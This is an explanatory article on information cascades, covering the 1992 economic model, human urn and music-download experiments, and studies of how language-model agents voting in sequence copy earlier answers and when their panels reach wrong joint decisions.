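# Information cascades in groups of language-model agents: how early answers and speaking order shape joint decisions

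## What an information cascade is and how one starts

In an information cascade, people or programs that decide one after another repeat earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain fads and other cases where a whole population settles on the same, often poor, choice. The theory is also relevant to groups of language models, because in many of these groups the models answer in turn and read the answers before theirs.

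Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier has broken a contract. It sets up a panel of eleven agents, each an instance of a language model that receives a prompt and returns a judgment, and gives each agent a different batch of the correspondence. The agents vote yes or no in turn, and each sees the votes before its own (a sequential protocol). An agent's private signal is the information it has apart from the other votes, which in this case is its batch of letters. The votes it can see are the public history. Agent 5's letters point to a breach, but it sees that three of the four agents before it voted no, and it votes no as well. If it would have voted no whatever its letters contained, agent 6 can learn nothing from that vote.

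A panel is in an information cascade once the agents' choices no longer depend on their private signals, so later votes add no information. The cascade is wrong if the agents are choosing the incorrect option. Herding is a looser term for later agents all making the same choice, whether or not they ignore their signals. For example, eleven agents whose letters all prove the breach will all vote yes without ignoring their signals. Conformity is the movement of one agent's answer toward the answers it sees. Telling these apart requires an independent baseline, which is the set of answers the same agents give when they see nobody else's. The simplest way to get it is a blind vote, in which each agent votes before seeing any other vote.

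### The model of 1992

The theory goes back to two papers from 1992. In Abhijit Banerjee's model, people look for one winning point on a line. Some have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. A near miss wins nothing. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that anyone who sees a predecessor pick a point therefore does better to copy it exactly than to pick one nearby, and the crowd can settle on a wrong point.

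Most later work builds on a simpler version from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The true answer is yes or no, each equally likely at the start. Every agent receives a private signal that points to the true answer with probability q, which is above one half. The signals are independent given the true answer. Agents see all earlier votes but not the earlier signals. They know q, want only to be right, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

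The updating is easy to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The log-odds start at zero because yes and no are equally likely at first. A yes signal adds a fixed step of ln(q/(1−q)), and a no signal subtracts it. For q = 0.7, the step is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. An agent takes the log-odds that the public history supports, adds or subtracts one step for its own signal, and votes yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the agent breaks the tie by following its own signal, as in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025).

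Agent 1 has only its own signal, so its vote reveals that signal to everyone. Suppose it votes yes, which raises the public log-odds by one step. If agent 2 also has a yes signal, its total is two steps and it votes yes. If agent 2 has a no signal, the two signals cancel, leaving a tie, and it votes no. Agent 2's vote matches its signal in both cases, so agent 3 can infer both earlier signals from the votes.

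If the first two votes were yes and no, they cancel, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1 was. If both were yes, the public log-odds are two steps up. A no signal would lower agent 3's log-odds by only one step, leaving them positive, so it votes yes whichever signal it receives. The cascade starts with agent 3 because its signal no longer affects its vote.

Agent 4 can work out that agent 3 would have voted yes with either signal, so that vote was certain whether the truth is yes or no. The ratio of the two probabilities is one, its logarithm is zero, and the public log-odds stay at two steps. Agent 4 therefore starts from the same log-odds as agent 3 and also votes yes with either signal, as does every later agent. *Steering the Herd* (2025), a paper on using a language model to guide such a sequence, states that a vote reveals the signal behind it only while the public belief,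 expressed as a probability, lies between 1−q and q. With q = 0.7, that range is 30% to 70%. A lead of two votes puts the belief at 84.5%, outside the range, and later votes don't change it.

In one run of the contract panel, the supplier did break the contract, so the correct answer is yes. Seven of the eleven private signals support yes.

| Agent | Private signal | Public log-odds before its turn | Sum with its own signal | Vote |
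|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | −0.85 | no |
| 2 | yes | −0.85 | 0 (tie) | yes |
| 3 | no | 0 | −0.85 | no |
| 4 | no | −0.85 | −1.69 | no |
| 5 | yes | −1.69 | −0.85 | no |
| 6 to 9 | yes | −1.69 | −0.85 | no |
| 10 | no | −1.69 | −2.54 | no |
| 11 | yes | −1.69 | −0.85 | no |

The panel votes ten to one that there was no breach. If the agents had read the same letters but voted without seeing each other's answers, they would have voted seven to four that there was a breach. Each agent reasoned correctly and gave the most probable answer based on what it could see.

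### How often eleven agents get it right

When the score is level, the next two signals are both right with probability q², both wrong with probability (1−q)², and otherwise split, which returns the score to level. A cascade is therefore correct with probability q²/(q² + (1−q)²). For q = 0.7 this is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%, and Wu and colleagues report the same value, 0.84, for signals of this accuracy. The public belief above froze at this value too, so agents that reason correctly are exactly as confident as they should be. The cascade starts after three or four votes on average.

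A panel of exactly eleven does slightly worse. There is a 1.3% chance (0.42⁵) that the first ten votes split evenly, leaving the last agent to decide alone with a 70% chance of being right. This brings the panel's overall accuracy to 84.3%. If the same eleven agents vote blind and the majority wins, the panel is right 92.2% of the time. Five blind votes already reach 83.7%, so voting in turn loses the benefit of about half the panel. The gap widens as agents are added. A blind majority of 101 agents is right more than 99.9% of the time, while 101 agents voting in turn are right only 84.5% of the time.

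The rule for breaking ties affects how often a cascade is correct. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent whose evidence is tied tosses a fair coin. This makes a second yes vote weaker evidence, since the agent may have held a no signal and voted yes because of the toss. Two matching votes are still enough to start a cascade, because together they outweigh one contrary signal. But the cascade's chance of being correct falls to q(q+1)/(2(1−q+q²)), which is 75.3% for q = 0.7, so almost one run in four produces a wrong cascade.

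Agents that all run the same model may well break ties in the same direction. If they all break ties toward yes, a single yes vote when the count is tied is enough to start a yes cascade, while a no cascade still needs a lead of two votes. The panel is then right 88.6% of the time when the true answer is yes and 62.0% of the time when it is no. Averaged over the two cases, its accuracy is the same as when agents break ties by tossing a coin.

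| How the eleven agents vote (q = 0.7) | Majority is right | All eleven agree |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 92.2% | 2.0% |
| In turn, ties go to own signal | 84.3% | 58% |
| In turn, ties go to a coin toss | 75.3% | 79% |
| In turn, ties always go to yes | 75.3% | 79% |

As the right-hand column shows, when eleven blind votes agree, the odds that they are right are more than 11,000 to 1. When eleven votes cast in turn agree, the odds are 49 to 9, because only the first two votes added evidence. Later voters follow those two, so unanimity is common in a sequential panel but is much weaker evidence than in a blind one.

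A tied agent loses no accuracy by voting with its own signal, since both options are equally likely to be right given what it knows. Later agents benefit because they can infer its signal from its vote. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues make a related point about overconfidence. An agent that slightly overrates its own evidence never tosses a coin to break a tie, and this improves, on average, every decision from the third agent onward. They also show that when agents do break ties by coin toss, seeing earlier votes yields less than half the long-run gain in accuracy that seeing earlier signals would, however accurate the signals are. At q = 0.7, seeing votes raises accuracy from 70% to 75.3%, which is about 18% of the gain from seeing signals.

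### Why a small piece of news can end a cascade

Agents who join a cascade add no evidence to it, so a cascade of a thousand agents rests on no more evidence than it had when it began. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed this in 1992 because it separates cascades from other causes of uniform behaviour. When people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product is more useful when others own it too, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break, but new followers don't make a cascade harder to break.

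A single piece of public evidence can break a cascade. In the yes cascade on the contract panel, the public log-odds stay at two steps. Suppose the company shows all remaining agents one more letter, which is as reliable as one agent's batch and points to no. The public log-odds drop to one step. The next agent with a no signal is in a tie and votes no, so its vote depends on its signal again and the panel starts to learn. Under the coin rule, the public log-odds in the cascade are lower, so a public finding with about 57% accuracy is enough to break it, even though each agent's own signal is 70% accurate.

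In a numerical example, Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a sequence of 1,000 people with signals that were 75% accurate, and occasionally released another signal of the same accuracy to everyone. Without these releases, the sequence ended in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one release per thousand people raised this to 0.86, and ten raised it to 0.98. However, public information that arrives before the first vote can leave some people worse off, because it can lead early agents to copy before they have revealed anything about their own signals.

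All of this assumes that agents understand that some votes merely copy earlier ones. *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) compares a Bayesian observer, which does understand this, with a naive one that treats every vote as an independent signal. Both start copying at the same point, but the Bayesian's public belief then stops changing, while the naive observer's keeps strengthening with each matching vote. After ten yes votes in a row at q = 0.7, the Bayesian is 84.5% sure of yes and the naive observer 99.98% sure. It then takes one contrary public finding to make the Bayesian consult its own signal again, and nine to make the naive observer do so. Cascades are therefore fragile when agents discount repeated votes, and a designer who relies on late evidence to correct a panel should first check whether its agents do this.

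### When some signals are very strong

In the binary model, no single signal can outweigh a lead of two. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied signals of varying strength in 2000 and found that the outcome depends on whether signal strength has a ceiling, as the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains. If no private signal can move the log-odds by more than some amount M, an agent must ignore its signal as soon as the public log-odds exceed M, and the group can settle permanently on the wrong answer. If signals have no ceiling in either direction, an agent may occasionally hold evidence of any strength, so a contrary vote is always possible and the group eventually settles on the correct answer with probability one.

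Suppose, for example, that each agent's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 1/2 + s when the true answer is yes and 3/2 − s when it is no. The strongest signal for yes, s = 1, is three times as likely under yes as under no, so a single signal can never make an agent that starts at even odds more than 75% sure. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, signals near 1 are almost conclusive. Such signals are rare, but one can outweigh a long run of earlier "no" answers.

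When signals vary continuously in strength up to some maximum, a group can enter what economists call a limit cascade. Each agent still has some chance of choosing differently from those before it, but that chance shrinks so fast that eventually nobody does, and the group may stay wrong forever. An outside observer would have a hard time telling a limit cascade from a full one.

An agent that runs a program and watches it crash, or finds the signed termination letter, has a strong signal. It should vote according to that signal, however many earlier agents with weak evidence voted the other way. Bayesian agents after it would infer that only an agent with exceptional evidence breaks a long run, so its vote can outweigh all the copied votes before it, although a simple vote count would treat it as just one vote.

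The theorem concerns infinite sequences, so it offers limited assurance for a panel of eleven. Learning with unbounded signals can be extremely slow, and nobody can establish from data whether very rare, very strong signals exist. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that if acquiring private information takes even a little money or effort, agents eventually stop acquiring it, however strong it might have been. The same applies to an agent that can choose between running a slow document search and relying on nine visible yes votes.

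### Three things that go by the name of cascade

Papers on language models use the word for at least three processes, and a cure for one need not work on another.

In the cascades described so far, agents have their own evidence but stop acting on it. Other papers use "cascade" to mean an error that one agent makes and later agents in a pipeline copy. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies a financial analysis pipeline with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any statement of confidence. If the researcher gives a false figure, the analyst reasons from it and the writer then states it confidently. Checking at the end of the pipeline reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the material needed to check them was no longer available. *Hallucination Cascade*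 (2026) uses the word in the same way, but each agent in its sequence receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses it this way, for a "seed error" that later agents accept uncritically.

The analyst in the financial pipeline has no private signal to ignore, because it lacks access to the sources. A blind vote would be pointless there, since an analyst who cannot see the researcher's text has nothing to judge. On the contract panel, every agent has documents, but seeing the others' votes keeps it from using them.

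Network researchers use "cascade" to mean the spread of a post from account to account. They measure how many people pass it on and how far it travels. This kind of cascade doesn't need to have a correct answer, and a post can reach millions because each reader separately found it funny.

Some studies fall between these uses. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) have agents recommend songs while showing them how many earlier agents recommended each one. They call the self-reinforcing counts runaway cascades. They cite both 1992 papers, and earlier choices feed into later ones in the same way. But no song is the correct answer, and they measure how far a population's recommendations drift from those it makes when agents choose independently. This drift can happen while every agent still gives its own judgment some weight.

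### What counts as a private signal when every agent runs the same model

People on a committee have different memories and experience, but language-model agents in a group may be copies of one model with identical training. Whether the cascade model applies to them depends on what information, if any, each agent has that the others lack.

The clearest case is one in which agents read different documents. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) had agents built on the model Mixtral-8x7B judge in sequence whether a user spreads hate speech. Each agent read a different piece of the user's writing, drew a private one-bit signal from it, and shared only its verdict. Jain and Krishnamurthy estimated from training data that a single signal was right 80% of the time. Two sample runs from different starting beliefs both ended in cascades, one of them on the wrong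 verdict. They also prove that such a sequence must enter a cascade after finitely many agents. However, Mixtral only turned the text into the signal, and a separate program applied Bayes' rule and chose the verdict. The copying therefore came from the formula, so the runs illustrate the theory but do not show how a language model would weigh votes by itself.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) leaves that weighing to the model. In one of its tasks, the prompt describes a patient with one symptom, states that the symptom indicates appendicitis with 66.7% probability, and adds the diagnoses of one to three colleagues who are each right equally often. This closely matches the signal in the 1992 model because the prompt states q. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In real work, agents seldom get such a number, and an agent with a batch of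 letters must judge for itself how strong the evidence in them is.

Tools, like documents, can give an agent private information, because an agent that can query a database or run code gets results that the others do not have. Roles are a more doubtful source of private signals. Telling an agent to act as a lawyer or an accountant may lead it to notice different parts of the same file, which is a kind of signal, but it adds no new facts. In the song experiment of Hashemi and colleagues, personas with demographic attributes and favourite genres gave each copy of a model its own taste, which is a reasonable private signal for choosing music but a poor one for judging a breach of contract.

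If all agents receive the same prompt, file and tools, only sampling noise can make their answers differ. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so one model can respond differently under identical conditions, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes. One response may follow a line of reasoning that another misses. Here q is the share of responses that reach the right answer to the question. With identical prompts and the randomness switched off, the eleven agents would normally all return the same answer, so their blind votes would carry no more information than a single vote.

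With this kind of noise, q is also not guaranteed to exceed one half. On a question that the model gets right in 40% of draws, a majority of eleven blind votes is right only 24.7% of the time. Agents that answer in sequence and copy once one answer leads by two are right about 31% of the time, which is better than blind voting but still worse than a single draw. Agents built on one model also make correlated errors, meaning that they get the same items wrong even when they cannot see each other's answers. This limits how much any way of counting their votes can improve accuracy.

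Sampled reasoning also differs from a document in that it doesn't exist until the agent produces it. Agent 5's letters exist whether or not it looks at the votes first, so someone can check later what they show. If the earlier votes are in the prompt from the start, they can shape the reasoning as the agent produces it, and the agent may never have an independent judgment that it could ignore.

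## What people do in cascade experiments

Economists use urns and coloured balls to test the cascade model on people. Each person privately sees a ball drawn from an urn, which gives them a signal of known accuracy. The experimenter also sees every ball, so they can distinguish people who follow the crowd against their own evidence from people whose evidence agrees with the crowd.

### Two urns and six people

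Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the experiment that most later ones build on. They used one of two urns without revealing which. Six people each drew a ball from it in private, and each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn. The six then announced in turn which urn they thought it was. Everyone heard the earlier announcements but saw only their own ball. Anderson and Holt paid those who guessed correctly.

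As in the contract panel, if the first two announcements match, everyone after them should announce the same urn. At this accuracy, two matching announcements make that urn four times as likely as the other. Drawing a ball that favors the other urn only halves those odds to two to one, so a later person should still follow the first two. Cascades of this kind formed in most of the periods in which the early announcements favored one urn. Under the 1992 model, with people following their own ball when the odds are tied, one in five of these cascades should settle on the wrong urn.

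Some people did not follow the cascade. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues reanalyzed 45 of these six-person sequences in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007). In 64% of them, a cascade formed and held to the last person, and in 27%, at least one cascade formed and broke. People went against the cascade more than 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it.

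Those two rates give a rough estimate of how much evidence a follower's vote provides. In a cascade on A, if A is right, two thirds of the next people hold a ball that supports A and one third hold a ball that contradicts it, so about 88% of them follow. If A is wrong, the proportions are reversed and about 82% follow. Seeing one more person follow therefore multiplies the odds on A by only 1.08, which is about a ninth of the evidence in one ball. A person who breaks away provides about two thirds as much evidence against A as one contrary ball. Among perfect Bayesian agents a follower's vote provides no evidence, so a long run of agreement among people is slightly better evidence than the theory predicts, but still weak.

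### Longer sequences

Goeree and colleagues ran the game with groups of 20 and 40 people, because a cascade has little time to fail in a group of six. Most participants were students at two Californian universities. Each urn held nine balls, split either five to four or six to three, so a drawn ball pointed to the correct urn 56% or 67% of the time. Everyone saw each guess on their screen as soon as it was made. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents.

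The experiments produced 322 sequences, and each contained at least one cascade, counted as starting when one urn led by two informative choices. Under the 1992 model, nearly all of these should have lasted to the end, but only 25 did. In sequences of 40 people, the five-to-four urns produced an average of 7.5 cascades lasting about two choices each, while the six-to-three urns produced 3.7 lasting nearly eight each.

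In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke away held a ball that contradicted the cascade, so breaks usually revealed private evidence. The next person often went back to using private evidence too, and more than 75% of the choices made directly after a break matched the chooser's own ball. Correct cascades lasted longer than wrong ones, and the last cascade in a sequence was right more often than the first.

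The term "self-correcting" can overstate how often groups recovered. When a wrong cascade broke, the next cascade was on the right urn in a little over 21% of cases and on the same wrong urn in the rest. When a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong in less than 6% of cases, and this difference moves a long sequence toward the truth. In two of the 322 sequences, everyone was wrong.

Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, more often when they expect to lose little by it. Someone who believes A is right with probability π chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))), where a higher λ means that choices follow beliefs more closely. At their estimate of λ = 4.23, a person who is 60% sure of A picks it 70% of the time, and a person who is 90% sure picks it 97% of the time. People whose own ball contradicts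 the crowd's answer are less sure of that answer and depart from it more often, so every choice still reveals some private information. Goeree and colleagues prove that in this model the public belief eventually converges on the truth, though this may take a very long sequence of choices.

### How much weight people give their own signal

Mistakes don't account for all the breaks. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 urn-type experiments, which gave him enough decisions to estimate which choice would have paid best in each situation. When people would have earned more by following the others against their own signal, they usually didn't. The average person gave up a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In a working-paper version, Weizsäcker reports that people in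 these situations earned 53% of what they could have, which is hardly better than guessing.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, object that its method can make rational behaviour look irrational. Weizsäcker calculated payoffs from estimates of how likely each urn was and how accurate the balls were, even though the experimenters had told participants both numbers. The exact threshold is therefore less certain than the finding that people give their own signal too much weight, which Goeree and colleagues also found using a different method. They added a parameter α to their model for the number of signals a person's own signal counts as, which is 1 for a Bayesian. The best fit was 2.46, which fell to 1.81 when they also let people differ in how deeply they reason.

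A two-to-one threshold also fits how signal accuracy affected the length of cascades. The middle column of this table gives the odds facing someone whose ball contradicts the first two choices, assuming those two followed their own balls.

| Accuracy of each ball | Odds that own ball is wrong | Sequences with a cascade that never broke |
|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 172 |
| 6/9 | 2 to 1 | 20 of 150 |
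| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The last row comes from a single extra session with 20 people, which Goeree and colleagues mention only in a footnote. It matters because the finding that human cascades are short-lived comes from sequences with weak signals. With stronger signals, the odds in favour of following were high enough to persuade even people who overrate their own evidence, and almost every cascade lasted. In the contract panel, where each agent's letters are right 70% of the time, the odds would be 2.3 to 1, which falls between the last two rows.

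People also pay for private evidence that they should not need. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small fee for each private signal. If everyone reasoned perfectly, the first person would buy a signal and everyone else would copy that person's choice. In the experiment, people bought far more signals than that.

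Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute the excess signal purchases to short chains of reasoning. To profit from copying, the third person has to infer what the second knew, which depends on how the second interpreted the first person's choice. They estimated error rates for each level of this reasoning and found that people's inferences became much noisier at higher levels. Someone who can't work out what information is behind a run of choices has a reason to buy a signal. These purchases cost the buyers money but give the group new evidence.

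### Counting copies as fresh evidence

People who reason only one step ahead may make a different mistake. They understand that each choice reflects something the chooser knew, but forget that the chooser was also watching others. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin analysed this error in 2010, and economists call the result naive herding. The naive observer in the comparison by Fedyaeva and colleagues follows Eyster and Rabin's model. In Anderson and Holt's game, if people break ties by going with their own ball, six matching announcements justify 80% confidence, but a naive observer would be 98.5% sure.

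The error has worse effects when people report how sure they are instead of just naming an urn. Suppose each person adds up all the log-odds reported so far, as if each report were based on a separate ball, and then adds their own ball. The second report already includes the first ball, so the third person counts that ball twice, once from each report. The fourth person counts the first ball four times, the second twice, and the third and fourth once each. The weight on the first ball keeps doubling, and by the eleventh person it is 512, equal to the combined weight of the other ten. The eleventh person therefore sides with the first ball unless all ten others contradict it. If the contract panel worked like this, its last agent would be right about 70% of the time, no more often than an agent working alone, but would usually be almost certain of its answer.

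The same person can be stubborn about their own signal and still herd naively. Someone who gives their own ball the weight of two and a half earlier choices will stick with it against two opposing choices but abandon it against twenty, even if those twenty were copied. They can thus be too slow to join a crowd and, later in the sequence, too reluctant to leave it. Goeree and colleagues report that a cascade became less likely to collapse the longer it had lasted. This is consistent with naive counting but doesn't establish it, because their own model, in which people read others' choices without bias, produces the same pattern.

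### Songs instead of urns

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran an experiment, usually called Music Lab, to study how hits arise in cultural markets. Unlike an urn experiment, it had no correct answer, and the experimenters did not set the strength of the evidence. Over 14,000 people visited a website where they could download 48 unknown songs for free. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

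All eight worlds started out identical, so if a song's success depended only on its appeal, it would do about equally well in each. According to *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009), which models the data, a song's quality was only weakly related to its market share. Visible counts made people herd, and a stronger social signal made success more unequal and harder to predict.

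Salganik and his colleagues ran the experiment twice to vary the strength of the signal, each time with eight worlds and an independent group. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) describes the stronger version, in which the site also sorted the songs by their current number of downloads. A popular song then had both a higher count and a better place on the page, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), a partial replication, points out this flaw and cites later work by Abeliuk and colleagues, in which the ranking added more unpredictability than the counts did. It also cites a version in a supervised computer laboratory that found no effect of social influence.

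In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether a false reputation can sustain itself. They gave songs misleading download counts and let new visitors choose. Some songs became popular because they already appeared popular, but the best songs regained their popularity in the long run. The false counts also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment with language models has a similar design.

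### When popularity drifts back

According to van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an early lead for a worse option lasts only if the next person chooses that option with a probability at least as high as its share of earlier choices. If the probability is lower, new choices pull the share down, which weakens the influence on the people who choose later.

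In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A if they saw nobody else's choice, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If the second group averages its own taste with the popularity it sees, 55% choose A. A's overall share is then 75%, assuming groups of equal size, and 45% of the third group choose it. If people keep averaging like this, A's share eventually falls back to 15%, even though the early accident influenced many choices.

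Van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier studies, each of which had shown that people follow others. One was Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer 37% of the time when the actors were unanimous and 9% when one person had answered correctly. Because 37% is far below the 100% agreement the participants faced, a chain of such people would soon return to the right line. In the Music Lab data, van de Rijt found that popularity had largely moved back toward appeal and was apparently still moving when the trials ended. He then ran an experiment with longer sequences, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

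The result is limited because his studies had to define the "better" option as the one that at least half of people choose when they have no information about others, or when both options look equally popular. A group that corrects itself in this sense returns to what its members would choose independently, which may be wrong on a hard question.

When people are nearly evenly split, social influence is also more dangerous than his example suggests, because it can sustain an early majority that would disappear on an easier question. Suppose 45% of people would choose A unprompted, and seeing any majority for A raises that by ten percentage points. Then 55% choose A and the majority sustains itself. If only 15% would choose A unprompted, the same influence raises that to 25%, and the early majority disappears.

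### Who gains when people trust themselves

Slight overconfidence helps later people because it leads those with evenly balanced evidence to follow their own signals. The stronger overconfidence found in these experiments can also delay the start of a cascade. If signals are right 60% of the time and people follow others only when the odds against their own signal exceed two to one, someone whose signal contradicts a lead of two faces odds of 1.5 to 1 and follows the signal. That person is right 40% of the time and would have been right 60% of the time by following the lead. But the choice reveals the signal to later people, and a cascade cannot start until one side leads by three. Such a cascade is right 77% of the time, compared with 69% for one that starts at a lead of two, but it starts after about eight choices on average rather than the four or so needed with Bayesian agents.

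People outside the laboratory are not always this stubborn. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices against their own signals. They also cite a study in which transplant patients refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. A kidney that several people have turned down may look defective even if the later ones were only copying the first.

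Everyday records are harder to interpret because they don't show what each person privately knew. Goeree and colleagues show that if the cascade model lets people always follow the crowd when their evidence is tied, it fits any sequence of choices under some set of private signals. The urn experiments avoid this problem. In them, people with weak signals trusted their own evidence too much and seldom stayed in a cascade for long.

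## Testing how far a single agent follows the others

The urn experiment is easy to run on a language model. The experimenter writes a private signal, its accuracy and some earlier verdicts into a prompt, then compares the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Models are easier to retest than people because the experimenter can change one item in the prompt and run the same agent again with no memory of the first run.

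### How much a vote counts against the agent's own evidence

In the 1992 model, an agent's own signal and an independent vote of the same accuracy each move the log-odds by one step. A real agent may treat either as worth more or less than that. Two weights can describe how it does so:

log-odds of yes = a × (own signal) + b × (sum of visible votes)

Each yes counts as +1 in the formula and each no as −1. A Bayesian agent that sees independent votes has a = b = 1. A regression can estimate both weights from a model's answers to many prompts with different combinations of signals and votes.

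*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* used this method on its nine models, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the appendicitis task, the models did a legal task (acquittal or conviction) and an investment task (a venture capital or a conservative investment). Each task had one private clue and one to three advisers. The model reasoned step by step and gave an answer with a confidence between 50 and 100. Each model went through the 52 cases in each task three times.

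The last two columns of this table cover the cases in which the clue and the verdicts cancelled each other out, for example when a single adviser contradicted the clue. In these cases, a Bayesian would give each answer a 50% probability.

| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on one verdict | Confidence in own signal at even odds | Choices that followed own signal at even odds |
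|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 46% | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 48% | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 50% | 61% |

The regression estimated separate weights for human and AI advisers, but the two weights were almost identical in all three tasks. Labelling a vote as coming from an AI therefore did not reduce its influence.

In the legal and medical tasks, one adviser's verdict counts for more than the agent's own signal. An agent that always acted on these weights would copy the first vote it saw, so a cascade would start with agent 2 instead of agent 3. With the legal weights, a panel of eleven would be right 55% of the time, no better than one agent alone. If each agent alone is right 55% of the time, eleven Bayesian agents voting in turn would reach 59.8%, and a majority of eleven blind votes would reach 63.3%. The legal weights make one adviser's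 verdict worth 1.9 of the agent's own signals, whereas Goeree and colleagues estimated that their human participants counted their own ball as about two and a half signals.

The models' choices were less extreme than would be expected from the weights. At even odds in the legal task, the models followed their own signal 40% of the time. If agent 2 did this whenever its evidence contradicted agent 1, and always agreed otherwise, its agreement would provide about a quarter as much evidence as an independent vote. In the medical task, the adviser had the larger weight, but the models followed the private clue in a small majority of choices.

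One likely reason for the mismatch is that the weights describe the models' stated confidence better than their choices. The weights imply 46% and 48% confidence in the agent's own signal at even odds in the legal and medical tasks, which matches what the models reported on average. A model can vote with its own signal but report slightly less confidence than when it votes with the adviser. The choices are the better guide for a panel that passes on only votes, but the weights also matter if the panel passes on or averages confidence.

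The study's design gives only limited support for its conclusion that high uncertainty makes models rely on the crowd. Each task had a single level of accuracy, so the legal result could come from the 55% accuracy or from something about the legal prompt. The overweighting is also small in absolute terms. At 55% accuracy, one verdict should shift the log-odds by only 0.2, so a weight of 1.55 raises an undecided model's confidence to 57.7% instead of 55%. Rounding confidence to familiar numbers could produce a difference of that size.

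The study also describes the pattern as universal across the nine models, because the regression found no variance between them. But that regression let the models differ only in a general preference for the first-listed option, so it could not have detected differences in how they weighed signals and votes. The choices at even odds varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3. Anyone who builds a panel should therefore test the model they plan to use rather than rely on the averages.

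The prompts stated each adviser's accuracy as it would be "in the absence of other information", so the advisers' verdicts counted as independent evidence. In a sequential protocol, later voters may copy earlier ones, and the experiment does not show whether models discount their votes. If models don't, low weights on each vote would offer little protection. An agent that applied the investment weights to ten matching votes that contradict its own signal would be 99.5% sure that the votes were right. A Bayesian who knew that only the first two voters had used their own evidence would be 70% sure.

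A small change to the prompt would test whether a model discounts votes that may have been copied. The model would read either that the advisers voted blind or that each one saw the earlier votes before voting. If three votes match, a Bayesian gives the third no weight in the second version. If a model's answers and confidence are the same in both versions, it is treating copied votes as independent evidence.

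### Changing the evidence while the votes stay the same

A regression requires the accuracy of each agent's evidence, which is rarely known for real panels. Based on the definition of a cascade, an experimenter can test for one without this number by keeping the other agents' votes fixed, changing one agent's private evidence, and checking whether its vote changes.

An experimenter could show agent 5 on the contract panel the same four earlier votes with either letters that point to a breach or letters that point to none, running each version many times because answers vary between runs. Suppose that when agent 5 cannot see the other votes, it votes yes in 80% of runs with the breach letters and 30% with the others. When it sees three no votes out of four, those rates fall to 25% and 20%. Seeing the votes has reduced the effect of the letters from 50 percentage points to 5, so the agent is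 close to a cascade. If both rates had fallen but stayed 50 points apart, the agent would be conforming, but its vote would still depend on its letters.

For a finer measure, a tester can gradually strengthen the agent's contrary evidence and record how strong it must be before the agent votes against the others. In *Steering the Herd*, a planner can give each agent a signal of a different accuracy. After two matching votes on the contract panel, a Bayesian agent follows contrary evidence once the accuracy of that evidence exceeds the public belief of 84.5%. In the paper's simulations with language models as planner and agents, the planner's behaviour broadly matched the theory. However, the paper attributes the main deviations to non-Bayesian reasoning, so a builder should measure the switching point rather than assume it.

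Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used the fixed-votes test in a trading experiment. They repeated a 2009 study by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader knew the current price and the trading history, and said what they would do if they received a white signal and if they received a blue one. A white signal meant there was a 70% chance that the asset was worth 100, and a blue signal meant there was a 70% chance that it was worth 0. A trader who would buy with either signal, or sell with either, was in a cascade.

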